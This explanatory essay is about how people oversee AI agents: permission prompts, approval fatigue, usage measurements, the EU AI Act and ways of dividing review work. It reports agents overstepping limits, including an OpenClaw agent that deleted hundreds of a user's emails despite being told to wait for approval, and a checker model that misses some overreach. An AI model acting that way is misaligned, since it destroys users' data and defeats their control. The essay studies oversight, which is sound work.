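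Each part takes effort, and people who trust an agent tend to put in less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One watched YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless something had stopped working. Understanding an action can take more effort than seeing it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The user would have to open the script to make an informed decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users also have to do all this while pursuing their own goals, so the person responsible for catching mistakes is usually thinking about something else.

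### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest measurements of how people divide this work. It covers Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Claude classified the data because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading it.

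Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

The two trends are compatible because a user who turns off permission prompts can no longer use them to refuse actions. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions in a turn and the user doesn't want two of them. If she approves each action by hand, she can refuse those two without interrupting, but with prompts off, interrupting is the only way to stop them before the turn ends. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and may also have learned when to step in.

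That is plausible, but the rates could rise together for other reasons. Experienced users may take on harder jobs with longer turns, which give them more chances to interrupt. People who dislike the tool may give up long before their 750th session. The researchers plotted both rates against experience but did not show whether people interrupted more in auto-approved sessions. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have been changing a setting they had never wanted. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode, so the same measurements today would probably look different.

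Interrupting an agent isn't always a sign of careful supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If this mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. In the other 97 or so turns, experienced users either saw nothing to correct, waited until the end or weren't looking.

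Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of around 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a terminal closely for that long.

Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, interruptions were more common (4.5% of turns) than questions from the agent (about 3%). Different definitions may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's reasons why Claude stops include offering a choice of approaches (35%), gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%) and requesting passwords or access (12%), while clarifying a vague request accounts for only 13%. If an agent finishes a plan and says it could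 proceed in either of two ways, one labeller might count a question and another a completed turn. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters, who may also give fuller instructions or choose settings that discourage questions. Applying the same labels to both collections would show how much of the difference is due to definitions.

### Whether approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure is compatible with fatigue but doesn't demonstrate it, because attentive users would also approve most requests from an agent that mostly asks for sensible things.

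Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 50 of them go beyond what the user wants. The table gives invented figures for two users who both approve 93% of the requests.

| | Unwanted requests refused (of 50) | Acceptable requests refused (of 950) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each prompt | 45 | 25 | 930 |
| Clicks without reading | 4 | 66 | 930 |

A researcher can tell these users apart only by knowing which requests they should have refused. The better evidence therefore comes from cases where something was wrong.

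In one such test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which exceeded the user's request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The participants had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own mail. Still, having a person approve an action doesn't ensure that it stays within the request.

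*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, but the 31 cases suggest that some poor approvals come from unclear prompts rather than tired users.

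Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said that their decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They were more cautious about sensitive data and destructive actions. These answers suggest that they weren't approving actions out of habit, although people may describe their decisions as more careful than they are. The researchers advise software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people can also keep approving actions because they are tired.

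Habit and justified confidence can also begin in the same way. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The early checks gave that person a reason for confidence. Leaving similar work unchecked is sensible if a violation has become too unlikely to justify the effort of checking. It becomes a habit when the person would approve a different and riskier request just as quickly. Watching what people do when the risk changes would therefore be more informative than counting their approvals. A researcher could add a few clearly unwanted requests to a harmless test job and see whether users refuse them or at least take longer to answer.

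People can also check carefully and still miss the problem. In a second study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced an error. They readily found the error when it made a test fail, but when the visible tests passed, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Many were confident because they had misread evidence that exposed the error, or had run general checks that couldn't have exposed it, since a program can run on ordinary input and still fail on the unusual input that matters.

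### The inbox that an agent deleted

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email. She had good reason for confidence because the arrangement had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before doing anything.

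An OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta researcher's emails without asking. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces her post of 23 February, in which she says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." She stopped it by ending its processes on that computer. Afterwards the agent told her it had archived or deleted hundreds of emails.

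These events come from Yue's own account and the messages she shared. The cause is less certain. According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, Yue said that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. That would explain why the smaller inbox caused no trouble. But agents also break rules that are still in their context, so the timing alone doesn't prove that compaction was the cause.

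The agent's apology doesn't help explain what caused the deletions. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have given that answer whether or not the instruction had been in its context during the deletions.

The weeks of success were evidence only about small inboxes. If compaction was the cause, more tests at that size would not have revealed the problem. Her confidence could have been well calibrated for the test inbox but too high for the real one. A better trial would have used a copy of the full inbox, or given the agent permission to read mail but not delete it. A block enforced outside the model would have prevented deletions even if the agent had lost or ignored her instruction.

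Her experience also shows why users need a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on messaging it. A message saying "stop" may work only once the software passes it to the model and the model acts on it. A stop control should cut off the agent's tools directly, from whatever device the user has at hand. The accounts don't establish why her phone messages failed, but anyone planning to leave an agent running could first try stopping it during a harmless job.

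### Overseeing work one didn't write

Users of a coding agent may be free to inspect its work and still not understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only general advice and short snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

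The students who used the agent produced more accurate games in less time. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code and could see only the snippets in the questions.

| What the question tested | Agent users' score | Chatbot users' score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Picking their own code from two equivalent snippets | 59% | 96% |
| Explaining what a piece of code was for | 63% | 86% |
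| Predicting the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second type of question, so agent users could barely recognise their own programs. Remembering the exact wording of code may not matter much for oversight, but knowing what the code is for matters more, and agent users were 23 points behind on that. They were about level at predicting what a change would do, which suggests they still had some grasp of how the game worked.

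The students then had to add features without the agent. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups, apparently because agent users started with better code but understood it less. Nobody had to find a mistake the agent had made, so the experiment measured something oversight depends on rather than oversight itself. The students were also earning course credit, and the agent used GPT-4.1, an old model. A newer agent might write clearer code, or it might write so much more code that users understand even less.

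The seven students who at some point approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. The first group also had more background knowledge. The difference in scores remained after Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, but they call the analysis exploratory, and the groups are too small to show that reviewing each file improves understanding. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average.

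Agent users preferred the agent even though they knew that they understood less. This is reasonable for a game that someone will play once and throw away, but less so if the user will later have to judge the agent's changes to the same program, because each change she doesn't understand makes the next one harder to assess.

### Matching interventions to trust

If a user's attention depends on her trust, software could slow her down when she is too trusting and give her more information when she is too doubtful. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with people who answered school science questions and with doctors who diagnosed written cases. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their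 trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

When doctors' trust in the AI was high at the start of a question, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then showed users an explanation supporting the recommendation when their trust was below 5, or reasons it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance, which is the rate at which people accepted wrong advice plus the rate at which they rejected correct advice. Supporting explanations reduced it by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Reasons for doubt reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The paper's headline figure of "up to 38%" is therefore the best result in one setting.

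Explanations generally helped people less when they appeared with every recommendation than when they appeared only at certain times, and in some settings people did worse with constant explanations than with none. A forced ten-second pause also helped when users' trust was high, but a message claiming that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when their trust was low.

Most of these experiments used simulated recommendations, and even the one with a real language model tested advice rather than an agent's actions. Users of agents rarely learn right away whether each decision was right, and the software normally has no measure of how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each interaction, but their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with users' ratings and were poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust. Asking for a rating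 before every action would add another prompt for users to click through.

High trust may also be deserved, so it seems safer to base an agent's pauses on the consequences of an action than on how much the user trusts the agent. Every user would then have to wait before files are permanently deleted. Every user should also be warned when an action can't be undone, including those who already distrust the agent.

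### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act lists abilities similar to the four parts of oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

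Article 14 of the EU AI Act scales human oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, and doesn't require approval of every action. It covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, so an agent that sorts household papers would normally fall outside it. The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

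A stop button wouldn't be enough if nobody could reach it in time, and an overseer who doesn't understand the output can't sensibly decide to reverse it. The law makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, but the overseer still needs the time and attention to do so.

### Comparing ways to oversee an agent

There are four common ways to divide the work between the user and the software.

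| Arrangement | What it costs the user | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every step | A decision before each action, and waiting nearby while the agent works | Actions she approves without reading or understanding, and harm spread over several harmless-looking steps |
| Approving consequential steps | A few careful decisions, plus the work of defining "consequential" | Harmful actions that the rule or checker treats as routine |
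| Sampling | Reading a share of the actions afterwards | Most individual violations, and any harm done before the review |
| Keeping actions reversible | Little at first, then the work of noticing and undoing mistakes | Mistakes she never notices, and effects outside the system, such as a message someone has read |

In a hypothetical job with 200 actions, four break an instruction. If reading each approval prompt properly takes ten seconds, reviewing every step takes the user 33 minutes, and she can't leave while the agent runs. If she catches half the violations, about the share of faulty recommendations that people caught in Zheng's experiment, two still get through.

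Approving only consequential steps could take far less time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, a job with 200 actions would contain one or two irreversible ones, and the user could spend several minutes on each. But Claude made the estimate, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where users can undo a great deal. An agent that sends mail or pays bills would presumably need approval more often.

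Someone or something also has to identify the consequential steps. In auto mode, Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without review, because developers can usually reverse them, and sends riskier actions to a checker model. Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite a project's history.

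A stricter checker would miss fewer overstepping actions but interrupt harmless work more often. A faster first filter missed 6.6% of overstepping actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, compared with 0.4% for the full system. In a job with 200 ordinary actions, that is 17 needless blocks instead of about one. Anthropic accepts the full system's higher miss rate and says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

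Users can define for themselves which steps are consequential, but their rules may leave gaps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. This result is surprising, and it comes from one simulated day. One likely difficulty is that people writing rules have to anticipate what an agent might do, whereas an approval prompt shows them an actual request.

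Sampling is better for finding out how often an agent fails than for preventing a particular failure. If the user reads a random 10% of the 200 actions, her sample has about a 34% chance of including at least one of the four violations. Over five similar jobs the chance rises to 88%, so she would probably learn that the agent sometimes breaks her rules. The chance of catching any particular violation stays at 10%, so she would probably miss one that led to the loss of a lease.

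Choosing what to review can work better than sampling at random, provided the system's failures are easy to pick out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

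Reversible actions require the least attention from the user while the agent works, but they protect her only for a limited time. If a lease goes missing from her household papers, a backup copy helps only if she notices before she deletes the copy. Software can help by showing clearly whether it can undo an action and for how long, which Salerno and colleagues also recommend. They also want users to be able to rule out a whole approach, since someone who refuses one delete command may not want the agent to find another way to delete the same files.

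A combination makes sense for most jobs. The woman could let the agent sort a copy of her papers without interruption, since she can discard the copy if the result is poor. She could open a few folders to check that the years are right, and give her full attention to a single list of proposed deletions before the agent changes the originals.
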